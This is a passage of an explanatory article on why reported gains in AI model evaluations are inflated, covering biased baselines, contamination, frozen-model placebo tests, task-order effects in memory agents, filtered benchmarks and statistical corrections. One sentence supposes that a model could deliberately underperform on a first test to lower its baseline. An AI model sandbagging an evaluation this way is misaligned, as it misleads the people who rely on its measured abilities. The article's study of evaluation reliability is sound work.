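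Open-RS3's low score on retesting shows that the later score in a comparison needs the same scrutiny as the baseline. The scores from its individual runs had a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so ordinary variation would rarely lift one run 17 points above the average. Part of the difference could have come from the computers, since moving an Open-RS model between computing clusters changed its score by up to 8 points. The winner's curse may also have contributed if the developers had picked the best of several saved versions.

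Some gains also failed to carry over to a newer competition. LIMR, another version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rose from 20.7% to 30.7% on AIME 2024 but fell from 8.7% to 7.8% on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting, meaning the method improved results on familiar tests more than it improved general ability. Each competition has only 30 problems, so differences between the two sets could also explain some of the pattern.

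### More attempts and fewer refusals

A baseline can also be unfair because the original and trained models get different numbers of attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 0.3 on every problem, that chance is 30% with one attempt and 83% with five. Giving the original model one attempt and the trained model five would therefore produce a 53-point gain even if training had changed nothing. Real benchmarks contain problems that a model almost never solves, so the increase would usually be smaller.

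Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe such unequal budgets as a recurring pattern. They retested seven trained models with 32 single attempts per problem and compared the averages with 14 published scores. Eight of the published scores were higher than the retest and six were lower. The overstatement was mostly on AIME 2024, where six of the seven scores were too high and the average excess was about 5 points. On the other benchmarks, the published scores were slightly too low on average.

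This comparison covers only the trained models' scores, so it cannot show how much each gain would shrink against a fair baseline. Some of the published figures also used different ways of averaging attempts. Tu and colleagues therefore treat the table as evidence that scores depend on how the models are tested. They still consider this kind of training effective, but they object to claims of better reasoning that lack proper controls.

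Refusals can distort a baseline too. Suppose a model leaves 40% of questions unanswered and gets 17% of the others right, for an overall score of about 10%. If training makes it answer every question and it still gets 17% right, its score rises by 7 points without any gain in knowledge. In a test of factual questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 unanswered, while a version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions that all the compared models of that size attempted, their accuracy was almost the same, at 17.4% and 17.1%.

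### Questions the model had already seen

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, and often their answers, were in the data a model learned from. If the model recalled those answers equally well before and after further training, contamination would raise both scores equally. But a prompt or answer format that keeps the model from recalling them lowers the baseline. Training may then enable the model to recall the memorised answers, which looks like better reasoning.

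Wu and colleagues tested whether models had memorised MATH-500 problems by showing them only the first 60% of each one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released in 2025, after the Qwen model, neither model reproduced any endings, and the Qwen model's accuracy on the incomplete problems fell to 2.0%. Tu and colleagues got a similar result when they showed 80% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 58.0% of the MATH-500 problems correctly, but none from AIME 2025.

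Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, and repeated the training. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the scores. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made the model worse. They conclude that contamination explains the success of random rewards on MATH-500.

The evidence that the Qwen model had memorised much of MATH-500 is very strong. It is less certain that memorisation explains all of the gain from random rewards, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new to the model. A habit that helps on MATH-500, such as writing out a short program, might not help with arithmetic. Other papers disagree about the mechanism. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces it to parts of the network that switch the model from reasoning to recall, while *Exploration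 vs Exploitation* (2025) emphasises that random rewards change how varied the model's answers are. *Mirage or Method* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relates the conflicting results to how well a model already suits the task.

### Accident, convenience and manipulation

Baselines can be too low because of accidents, convenient choices or deliberate manipulation. The mismatch in numerical precision looks like an accident, as does a program that fails to recognise a correct answer. The English primary schools' cautious grading is more like a convenient choice. Researchers make a similar choice when they spend weeks tuning the settings for their own method but test the original model once with the defaults. Each decision may be easy to defend, but together they favour the new method.

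Honest mistakes can also inflate published gains, even when they are as likely to raise the measured baseline as to lower it. Suppose ten teams test useless methods, and five measure baselines 5 points too low while five measure them 5 points too high. The first five teams see gains of 5 points and publish. The other five see losses and either look for the fault or abandon the project, so the average published gain is 5 points.

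Deliberate manipulation means making a choice because it lowers the baseline. North Carolina's schools are the closest case, since their results are consistent with a deliberate response to the bonus rules. Chandak and colleagues attribute the low baselines in the AI papers to faulty evaluation settings. They ask researchers to release their trained models and every individual answer, so that others could find such faults whatever the motive. A model could lower its own baseline by underperforming on the first test, but format errors and unsuitable prompts are simpler explanations for the low scores in these papers.

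## Whether a gain appears when nothing has improved

Even with a fair baseline, an evaluation method may show gains for a system that has not changed. Rothstein tested value-added models for this by looking for teachers' effects in a year before those teachers had taught the students, and the height study did so with students' height, which teachers cannot influence. AI evaluators can run a cleaner placebo test by putting an untrained copy of the model through the same evaluation as the trained one and counting its gains, all of which must be false.

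In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on maths problems for three rounds. One method, STaR, kept answers that matched the correct solution, and another kept answers that agreed with the majority of eight attempts. For comparison, a third version of the model learned from correct answers written by a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The untrained copy, or frozen control, took the same tests.

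### An unchanged model that seems to learn and forget

An average score can stay the same while a model learns ten problems and loses ten others, so many researchers now count the problems learned and lost. The simplest way is to collect one answer per problem at temperature 0 before and after training. When Xu and colleagues collected answers this way twice from the same untrained model, it seemed to learn 6 of 200 MATH-500 problems and lose 9. On a set of 1,163 problems, it seemed to learn 100 and lose 120.

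Most of these changes came from the rounding differences that batching causes. Sending the requests one at a time instead of 64 at once reduced the changed results from 16 to 4 out of 200. The changes had little to do with ability. One problem counted as lost although the model solved it in 89.8% of 128 other attempts both times, and another counted as learned although its success rate fell from 13.3% to 2.3%.

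Xu and colleagues therefore used the success rate over 128 attempts. Near 50%, that rate has a standard error of √(0.25/128), or 4.4 percentage points. They counted a problem as solved at 59% or above and unsolved below 41%, about two standard errors either side of 50%. A problem in between kept its previous status. Under this rule, none of the 200 problems went from unsolved to solved for the untrained model, and one went from solved to unsolved.

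### Solving a problem for the first time

It is harder to tell whether training enables a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. One measure, called expansion, is the number of problems that the trained model solves at least once, among those the untrained model failed on every attempt. Xu and colleagues applied it to 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions. The untrained model failed all 128 attempts on 25 of them. In another 128 attempts at each of those 25, the same untrained model solved seven, each exactly once.

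This is regression to the mean after selecting problems that the model failed. Some of the 25 problems may have been out of reach, but on others the model had been unlucky. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems in any one attempt. The chance that it fails 128 times in a row on a given problem is 0.99¹²⁸, or 28%, so about 28 problems will look out of reach. In the next 128 attempts at each, it will solve about 20 of those 28 at least once. Expansion also counts changes in only one direction, so it excludes at least two AIME problems that went from one or two correct answers to none.

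Xu and colleagues evaluated the untrained model afresh at the start of every training experiment. This gave them eleven evaluations and 110 ways to pair one as "before" with another as "after". On average, the untrained model "expanded" to 17.6% of the problems it had failed in the "before" evaluation, with a range of 0 to 36.4%. STaR's result of 32% and the three majority-vote results of 17%, 19% and 36% all fall within that range, so none of them is good evidence of new ability. The versions trained on the larger model's answers reached 55 to 67%, well above the range.

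### Why a stricter threshold failed

Since all seven false expansions were single correct answers, an obvious remedy is to require two. That removes every false expansion in the first comparison, but not in the others:

| Correct answers required | First comparison | Average of 110 comparisons | Highest of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.8% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0% | 2.3% | 8.7% |
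| 5 | 0% | 0.3% | 4.0% |

In the example with 100 problems, the model would still get at least two correct answers on about 10 of the 28 that had looked out of reach. The zero in the first comparison was partly luck, so a researcher who relied on it could mistake noise for learning. One majority-vote model expanded to 1 problem out of 21, or 4.8%. This is slightly below the 5.8% that the untrained model averaged, but it looks like a gain when compared with zero.

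The result of a placebo test is therefore also noisy. With four evaluations of the untrained model, the estimated false rate for a threshold of two could range from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four were used. It took nine evaluations to get reliably within two percentage points of the estimate from all eleven. Calculating the rate from the model's estimated success rates gave 4.4%, which is too low because this method gives no chance of success to any problem the model hasn't yet solved.

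### Which gains survived

Xu and colleagues replaced the threshold with a separate test for each problem. They pooled the untrained model's eleven evaluations, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem, and used Fisher's exact test to compare them with the trained model's 128 attempts. The test calculates how often chance alone would put so many of the correct answers among the trained model's attempts if training had made no difference.

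Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem and the trained model solved it once. If training made no difference, the correct answer was equally likely to be any of the 1,536 attempts. The trained model made 128 of them, so the chance that the answer came from it is 128/1,536, or 8.3%. With two correct answers, the chance that both came from the trained model is (128 × 127)/(1,536 × 1,535), or 0.7%. One success is therefore weak evidence that training helped, and two are fairly strong evidence. Xu and colleagues tested 60 problems at once, so they also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

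They checked the method by treating each evaluation of the untrained model in turn as the "after" result. It found no gains in any of the eleven. For the trained models, it found gains on these numbers of problems, grouped by how often the untrained model had solved them:

| Training | Change in average score | Never solved (10 problems) | Solved 1 to 5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
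| Majority vote, three runs | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 17, 3, 4 |
| STaR, one run | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Larger model's answers, three runs | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 3, 4, 2 | 7, 7, 6 | 26, 26, 25 |

Self-training produced real gains, but mostly on problems the model could already solve sometimes. Learning from the larger model also helped with 8 to 11 of the 22 problems the original model had solved rarely or never, while self-training helped with at most two. On the ten problems the original model had never solved, the difference between the methods was not statistically significant.

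The test could have missed small improvements. It had an 80% chance of detecting a gain on a never-solved problem only if training had raised the true success rate to about 2.4%. The experiment also covered only one family of models and a short period of training, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from longer self-training.

Many of the losses were real too. On the set of 1,163 problems, STaR learned 149 and lost 106, while its average score rose by 5.6 points. The untrained model, evaluated the same number of times, typically seemed to learn 10 and lose 8. More than half of STaR's losses were larger than 23 points, the most that any problem's success rate had moved between two evaluations of the untrained model. Majority-vote training caused similar losses. On one problem, which required counting the ones and zeros in a binary number, the original model succeeded in 104 of 128 attempts.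 After majority-vote training, it usually miscounted the ones and succeeded only 8 times.

### Faults that an unchanged copy cannot reveal

A frozen control exposes only the errors that occur without training. The version that learned from the larger model seemed to lose 177 of the 1,163 problems, more than either self-trained version. But it had picked up the larger model's long-winded style. After one round, 65% of its answers hit the length limit, up from 16.5%, and unfinished answers counted as wrong. Among finished answers, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%, though the problems it finished may have been easier. The frozen control could not have revealed this fault because its style never changed. Xu and colleagues found it by recording how many answers were cut off.

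The control also leaves out differences between training runs. On the same 175 problems, the model from one run of majority-vote training learned 20 and lost 11, the model from a second learned 19 and lost 29, and the model from a third learned 18 and lost 24. Even a precise evaluation of any one of these models would have been a poor estimate of the method's effect.

Noise can also produce false alarms about safety. In a test with ten harmful requests, self-training seemed to lower the model's refusal rate by 10 points. Xu and colleagues then ran the test three times on the same saved models, using 50 requests. The measured drop for the majority-vote model was 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. They concluded only that any real change was probably smaller than about 11 points.

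### When the order of tasks decides the result

Some agents improve without training by keeping notes on past tasks and consulting them later. The order of the tasks then matters, because an early success or mistake can affect every later task. This order effect is the closest AI counterpart to sorting bias in schools.

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested two such methods. Agent Workflow Memory saves the steps from successful tasks, while ReasoningBank also saves lessons from failures. The agents used GPT-5-mini to do web-browsing tasks, such as finding a product in an online shop. Ye and colleagues told the memory system whether each task had really succeeded, whereas earlier researchers had relied on a model's less accurate judgement.

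Earlier evaluations had used the benchmarks' default order, which tends to run from easy to hard. In two of the three task sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, an agent without memory solved about 75% of the first tasks but less than 40% of those after number 150. If an evaluator reversed such a sequence and compared the beginning with the end, an agent that cannot learn would seem to improve by more than 35 points. Ye and colleagues avoided this error by comparing agents with and without memory on the same tasks. They ran each method three times in the default order and three times in each of two random orders, with these average success rates:

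| Benchmark and method | No memory | Default order | First random order | Second random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points above the agent without memory when the tasks ran in their default order. If memory made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time (p = 0.23). With six runs, the gain was 1.4 points and p fell to 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive. When the tasks ran in random order, ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points below the agent without memory.

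Random order did not always hurt ReasoningBank, which did slightly better with it on VisualWebArena. With two other models on WebArena, random order again brought ReasoningBank below the agent without memory, by 3.6 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.0 point for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The agents' notes suggest how an early lucky guess can affect later tasks. When a map website failed to load, one agent estimated a driving distance from the straight-line distance between two coordinates. The estimate happened to be acceptable, so the agent saved the method and reused it on later map tasks. The earlier this method entered an agent's memory, the more often the agent used it. Better information about each task and about the browser's limits raised the score in the first random order from 49.8% to 52.7%, still below the 54.8% without memory.

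Such accidents could also make results vary more between runs. Ye and colleagues compared the standard deviations with and without memory in 24 cases, using two methods on 12 groups of tasks. Memory increased the standard deviation in 17 cases, reduced it in five and left it unchanged in two. On 180 tasks involving the software site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst of three runs grew from 4.4 points to 7.8 with ReasoningBank. But a standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise. With other models, memory increased variation in 7 of 12 cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about what we would expect if memory had no effect.

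### What random order fixes

Shuffling the tasks breaks the link between a task's difficulty and its place in the sequence. The average result over many shuffles measures how well a memory method works when tasks arrive in random order. A single shuffle can still favour or hurt the method by chance, and repeating that same order three times reduces only the noise between runs. Ye and colleagues used two shuffles, so their 4.5-point loss is a rough estimate of the average over all possible orders.

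One bad note can cause failures on dozens of later tasks, so results on the 812 WebArena tasks are not independent, and the usual standard error for a pass rate may be much too small. The spread between complete runs with the tasks in different orders is a better measure of the uncertainty.

A company that can train its agent on easy tasks first may have good reason to test the method in that order rather than a random one. But it shouldn't expect the same gain when customers send requests in whatever order they like.

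Shuffling also doesn't correct for an outdated baseline. ReasoningBank reported that its memory raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on 684 WebArena tasks from 46.7% to 53.9%. Ye and colleagues' agent, which used a newer model and different software, scored 55.3% without any memory on a set of the same size. The earlier gain may have been real, but this comparison can't show how much memory adds to a better agent. A retest of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the newer software is more informative. On all 812 tasks in the default order, ReasoningBank raised the model's score from 49.0% to 51.0%, a gain of 2 points instead of the original 7.2.

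### Benchmarks built from questions that earlier models failed

Developers often make a benchmark harder by keeping only the questions that current models get wrong. Scores can then rise later even if the models have not improved, for the same reason that an untrained model seems to solve new problems.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering each of 200 benchmark questions and no chance on another 800. If the benchmark's developers remove every question it answers correctly, about 900 remain, including about 100 that it missed by bad luck. The model scored zero on these 900 the first time, but it will average about 5.6% on a retest. A second model might be just as good on the original 1,000 questions but have its 50% chance on a different 200. All 200 of those questions stay in the benchmark, so the second model will average about 11.1%. It looks twice as good only because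 the developers used the first model to filter the questions.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, provides something close to a placebo test. Phan and colleagues screened the submitted questions with several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, and rejected those the models could answer. On the finished benchmark, the same four models scored 2.7%, 4.1%, 4.6% and 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to randomness in the models' answers and warn that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

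Luck may not explain all of those points, because the rule for multiple-choice questions allowed some correct guesses and experts revised questions after the screening. The scores still suggest how large the effect of retesting might be, and it could account for a rise of a few points but not for one from 8% to 50%.

The advantage of a model that was not used for the filtering is harder to measure. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied a related filter using 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four answers to each question, in eight random orders, and it picked the correct one 38.3% of the time. Ovcharov then removed the questions that Haiku had guessed correctly in at least five of the eight orders. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku's score fell to 20.4%, below the 25% expected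 from random guessing, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% from the answers alone.

GPT-5.6 is stronger than Haiku, so only part of its 31-point lead comes from the filter. On a sample of the removed questions, eleven of twelve other models scored between 52% and 79%. If GPT-5.6 scored 79% there, its lead on the full set would have been about 22 points, and filtering with Haiku would have added about nine. This estimate is rough and concerns guessing from the options rather than ordinary test scores.

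*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that a test filtered using one model can be unfairly hard for other models built on the same pretrained model. A developer who switches to a different pretrained model might therefore see a gain on such a test even if the new model is no better overall.

Selecting questions that a model fails also selects faulty questions, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and a model solves 80% of the sound ones. It fails all 50 faulty questions and 190 sound ones, so faulty questions make up 21% of the resulting benchmark. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible answers.

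Correcting such faults can raise scores by more than many new model releases do. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revised version of the exam, raised the average accuracy of eight unchanged models by 7 to 10 points, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions that had contained errors. The reviewers partly relied on models to check the answers, which may have biased some corrections towards answers that models tend to produce. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), removing every task the audit flagged also raised models' average pass rate, by about 13 points on DABstep and by several points on the SWE-bench family of coding tests.

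Testing the old model again on the finished benchmark removes the part of the gain that comes from its bad luck during selection. Xu and colleagues did this after choosing 1,163 problems that the model had solved in roughly half of eight attempts. They discarded those results and measured a new baseline with 128 attempts. The old model is still at a disadvantage because its results determined which problems were chosen, so a comparison between two models that took no part in the selection is fairer. If the developers later correct the questions, both models need to take the corrected version. Otherwise, a model that scored 20% on the original exam and a successor that scores 28% on the revised one could be equally good.

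## Which statistical corrections work

Even with a fair baseline, a developer must decide how many runs to pay for and how much to discount the result. Some corrections for noise require new measurements, while others need only existing scores.

### How many runs to plan

The power of a comparison is its chance of detecting a gain of a given size if the gain is real. For two systems tested on the same fixed tasks,

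runs per system = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of one run)² / gain².

In the formula, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The median standard deviation in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment with coding agents was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, detecting a two-point gain takes 2 × 7.84 × 2.25/4 = 8.8 runs per system, which rounds up to nine. Comparing two systems on a 500-task benchmark then takes 9,000 attempts. Ten runs per system would be safer, because the formula treats the standard deviation as known and developers usually have to estimate it from the same runs.

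The number of runs rises with the square of the noise and falls with the square of the gain. In this table, 0.7 is the lowest standard deviation from the same experiment and 5.4 is the figure for LiveMCPBench:

| Standard deviation of one run | Runs for a 1-point gain | Runs for a 2-point gain | Runs for a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| 5.4 | 458 | 115 | 19 |

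With a standard deviation of 1.5 and one run per system, a developer would detect a true two-point gain only about 16% of the time. The measured gain would have to reach 4.2 points to count as significant, so any significant gain would be at least twice the true one.

This calculation leaves out the error that comes from testing only a sample of tasks. Suppose a change helps on some tasks and hurts on others, so that the true difference between the two systems' success rates has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. Sampling 500 tasks then adds a standard error of 20/√500, or 0.9 points, to the estimated gain on tasks of that kind. The power of nine runs falls from 80% to about 42%, and even unlimited runs would raise it only to about 61%. Reaching 80% with unlimited runs would take about 780 tasks.

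The calculation also assumes one planned comparison. If a developer tests 20 useless changes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Lowering the threshold for each test to 0.25% brings that chance back to about 5%, but raises the number of runs needed per system from 9 to 17. Differences between training runs and between computers would add more noise.

### Related questions and small benchmarks

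The usual standard error treats every question as independent. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), recommends clustered standard errors, which add up the deviations within each group of related questions before squaring them:

standard error² = sum over groups of (sum of the group's deviations from the average score)² / n².

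Suppose a benchmark has 100 passages with five questions each, and results on questions about the same passage have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the score is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what the usual formula gives, so the correct standard error is 3.9 points rather than 2.2. Miller found that clustered standard errors, which account for this correlation, could be more than three times the usual ones on popular benchmarks. For a gain, the evaluator calculates the clustered standard error from the differences between the two systems' results, which cancels the effect of a passage that is equally hard for both.

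Clustering is easy to calculate but needs a fair number of groups to be reliable. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from only 12 software repositories. Xu and colleagues, who estimated how much luck inflated the top systems' scores on it, repeated their analysis with the tasks from each repository kept together as a group. The estimated overstatement hardly changed, but the number of systems in the top tier fell from 13 to four. Twelve groups are too few to establish that the ranking is really that much clearer, and Xu and colleagues treat the result as a stress test.

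The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is also unreliable on small benchmarks because it relies on averages of many results being roughly normally distributed. If a model solves 29 of 30 competition problems, the interval runs from 90.2% to an impossible 103.1%. If it solves all 30, the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, argue that such intervals are often much too narrow on small benchmarks. Better formulas are easy to use. The Wilson interval, for example, gives 83.3% to 99.4% for 29 correct answers and 88.6% to 100% for 30.

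A better formula describes the uncertainty more accurately but does not reduce it. On a benchmark with 30 problems, an accurate interval is usually too wide to distinguish models ranked next to each other.

### Shrinkage in a live product

Shrinkage pulls each noisy estimate towards the group average, as in the teacher forecasts. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, applied it to Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where three of the four researchers work. In their system, AI agents study past conversations and write new versions of the chatbot's instructions. In each of eight cycles, the company randomly assigned users to the current instructions or to one of up to three candidates for about 48 hours. It then adopted the candidate with the largest increase in the share of users who returned the next day, provided it passed safety checks.

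Seven cycles produced a winner, but only two of the seven gains were convincing on their own. Multiplying the measured gains together gives a relative increase of 29.4%, but the winner's curse inflates that figure.

Zhu and colleagues estimated that the 19 candidates' true effects averaged 1.02%, with a standard deviation of 1.88%. The measurements had an average standard error of 3.05%, so noise was larger than the real differences between candidates. The first winner had a measured gain of 5.91% and a standard error of 5.00%. Its measurement gets a weight of 1.88²/(1.88² + 5.00²), or 0.12, so its shrunken gain is 1.02 + 0.12 × (5.91 − 1.02), or 1.6%. Multiplying the seven winners' shrunken gains together gives a total increase of 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. A simulation of the selection process gave 11.1%.

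The interval is probably too narrow because it treats the average effect of 1.02% as known. With 19 candidates this noisy, that average has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points. If the true average were zero, the same calculation would give a total gain of about 8%. The correction therefore shows convincingly that 29.4% was too high, but the right figure is much less certain.

Keeping some users on the original instructions throughout would have provided a direct check. The company ruled this out as a matter of policy because it believed those instructions were worse. Next-day returns across the whole product rose 13.7% over the same period, but Zhu and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation because the app was also changing in other ways.

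Shrinkage also does not test whether the measure is a good one. In the fourth cycle, a separate check excluded a candidate that had an acceptable result for returning users but was sycophantic in 13.8% of its messages, compared with 2.7% for the current version.

### Shrinkage in self-improving systems

Hu and Tang compared systems' measured gains with held-out scores. In 151 runs with 16 selection items, the systems overstated their gains by 10.8 points on average. When Hu and Tang shrank each accepted rewrite's advantage over the average rewrite in its round, using only scores the system had already recorded, the average overstatement fell to 0.7 points.

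Individual estimates improved much less. Their typical error (root-mean-square, which counts both bias and noise) fell from 15.5 to 10.7 points. With greedy acceptance, which keeps a rewrite whenever it scores higher than the current instruction, the average error ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points across combinations of model and task. Shrinkage removed too much on TREC, where the first rewrites brought large real gains, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K, where an error shared by all the rewrites in a round raised or lowered their measured gains together. Comparing the rewrites with each other could not reveal this shared error.

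With selection on 256 items, shrinkage slightly increased the typical error, from 4.7 points to 5.3. A developer can therefore use shrinkage to correct the average of many small, noisy experiments, but can't rely on it to estimate one system's gain.

### Correcting the score of a leaderboard winner

Xu and colleagues estimated the luck in a winning score with a method called the m-out-of-N bootstrap. A bootstrap draws repeated samples from the existing results to imitate what would happen with other tasks. On a benchmark with 500 tasks, the method works like this:

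1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep all the models' results on each task together. (The number is 500^0.9, rounded down.)
2. Rank the models on the drawn tasks, and subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a smaller sample contains more luck.
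5. Subtract the result from the published top score.

If the winners score 1.5 points higher on the drawn tasks on average, the correction is 1.1 points.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time, as many as in the original sample. It tends to correct too little when the leading models are nearly equal, because the lucky gaps in the original results carry over into the resamples and the original winner comes out ahead too often. Smaller samples are noisier, so the nearly equal models change places more often.

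Samples that are too small cause the opposite error. In the simulation of two models ten points apart, the winning score contains almost no luck, but the correction still subtracted 0.18 points with samples of 268 tasks and 0.82 points with samples of 41.

Xu and colleagues compared four corrections on 100 simulated leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew each model's true success rate. Errors are in points:

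| Correction | Average overstatement left | Share removed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 0% | 1.97 |
| Empirical Bayes shrinkage | 1.10 | 22% | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 68% | 1.62 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 85% | 1.55 |
| Sample splitting | 0.06 | 96% | 1.64 |

Empirical Bayes shrinkage, which estimates a group's average and spread from the data, probably did poorly because it used all 173 models as the group. Their abilities differ so widely that the noise looks small by comparison, so the formula barely changes the leaders' scores. But most of the luck comes from competition among the few models near the top.

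Sample splitting picks the winner on half the tasks and measures how much its score drops on the other half. The correction is the average drop over 200 random splits, scaled down to allow for the smaller samples. It removed nearly all of the average overstatement, but it varied more from one leaderboard to the next, so its typical error was larger than that of the m-out-of-N bootstrap.

The best correction reduced the typical error by only about a fifth. It subtracts the average luck of a winner, but a particular winner may have had much more or much less.

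In Xu and colleagues' split-half tests on 14 real benchmarks, the m-out-of-N correction reduced the average size of the error from 2.38 points to 0.73. It did worse on LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has only 50 tasks. The winner's score there was 7.8 points too high before the correction and 3.2 points too high after it.

The method needs no new runs, but it does need every model's result on every task, which many leaderboards do not publish.

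### Reporting what a tuning process delivers

A developer who tunes a system's instructions on a benchmark may want to know how well the tuning process would do on new tasks, rather than how one winner scored. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SIREN. After tuning, the developer fixes a shortlist of candidates and scores them on a separate set of questions. SIREN repeatedly splits those questions in two, using one part to give each candidate a weight and the other to measure the weighted average score. It then averages the results over the splits.

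Each question can affect the result by changing the weights or the measured scores. SIREN's confidence intervals account for both effects, but an interval that treats the winner as fixed does not. Zhang and colleagues proved that SIREN's intervals are valid for large question sets if small changes in scores produce only small changes in the weights. A rule that always picks the top scorer does not meet this condition without further assumptions.

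Because of the smooth weighting, a SIREN score is not necessarily a good forecast for the version that a developer releases. In the main experiments, a candidate's weight is proportional to e^score, with scores between 0 and 1. Suppose three candidates score 70%, 60% and 50% on the first part of the questions. Their weights are nearly equal, at 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. If they score 68%, 60% and 52% on the second part, the SIREN score is about 60.5%, although the developer would presumably use the candidate that scored 68%. A sharper weighting would bring the SIREN score closer to 68%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method and the tuning process may have different targets.

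The experiments tested eleven open models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Using SIREN instead of the winner's own score could change the conclusion about whether a tuned system beat the default one. The intervals are calculated for one completed search, so they do not show how much the result would vary if the developer ran the tuning again.

### Stricter rules for accepting changes

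A self-improving system could require stronger evidence before it accepts a change, rather than correct a lucky score afterwards. *PACE* (2026) proposes a rule of the same name that works like a series of bets. The system compares the candidate with the current version question by question and ignores questions where both get the same result. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half of what it has on the candidate at each remaining question, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. It accepts the candidate if the money reaches 20 units.

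If the candidate is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. This limit holds however often the system checks the total, so the system can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary test at the 5% level does not allow early stopping of this kind, because repeated checking raises the chance of getting a significant result by luck.

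*PACE* argues that a test with a fixed number of questions detects obvious gains as well as the paper's own method does, but misses marginal gains if it has too few questions and wastes evaluations if it has too many. In the paper's experiments, the PACE method accepted no false improvements in any setting tested. A stricter correction for the whole series of decisions was sometimes too cautious to detect the real improvement.

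The 5% limit applies to one decision, so over 20 independent decisions about useless candidates, the chance of at least one false acceptance could reach 64%. Most self-improving systems also first pick the best of several candidates and reuse the same questions in every round. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee no longer holds under either practice.

Hu and Tang tested several rules on single decisions, drawing new questions each time. McNemar's test also counts only the questions on which two versions differ, but uses a fixed number of questions. Select-then-confirm picks a candidate on half the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. The average change in held-out accuracy per decision, in points, was:

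| Rule | 16 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | −0.47 | +0.50 |
| McNemar's test at 5% | +0.06 | +0.49 |
| PACE | +0.02 | +0.43 |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | +0.55 |
| Always picking the truly best option | +1.40 | +1.61 |

With 16 items, the stricter rules avoided the loss mainly by accepting very little. PACE needs at least eight wins with no losses to reach 20 units, or ten wins with one loss, and a 16-item set rarely provides that many. With 128 items, greedy acceptance did about as well as the stricter rules.

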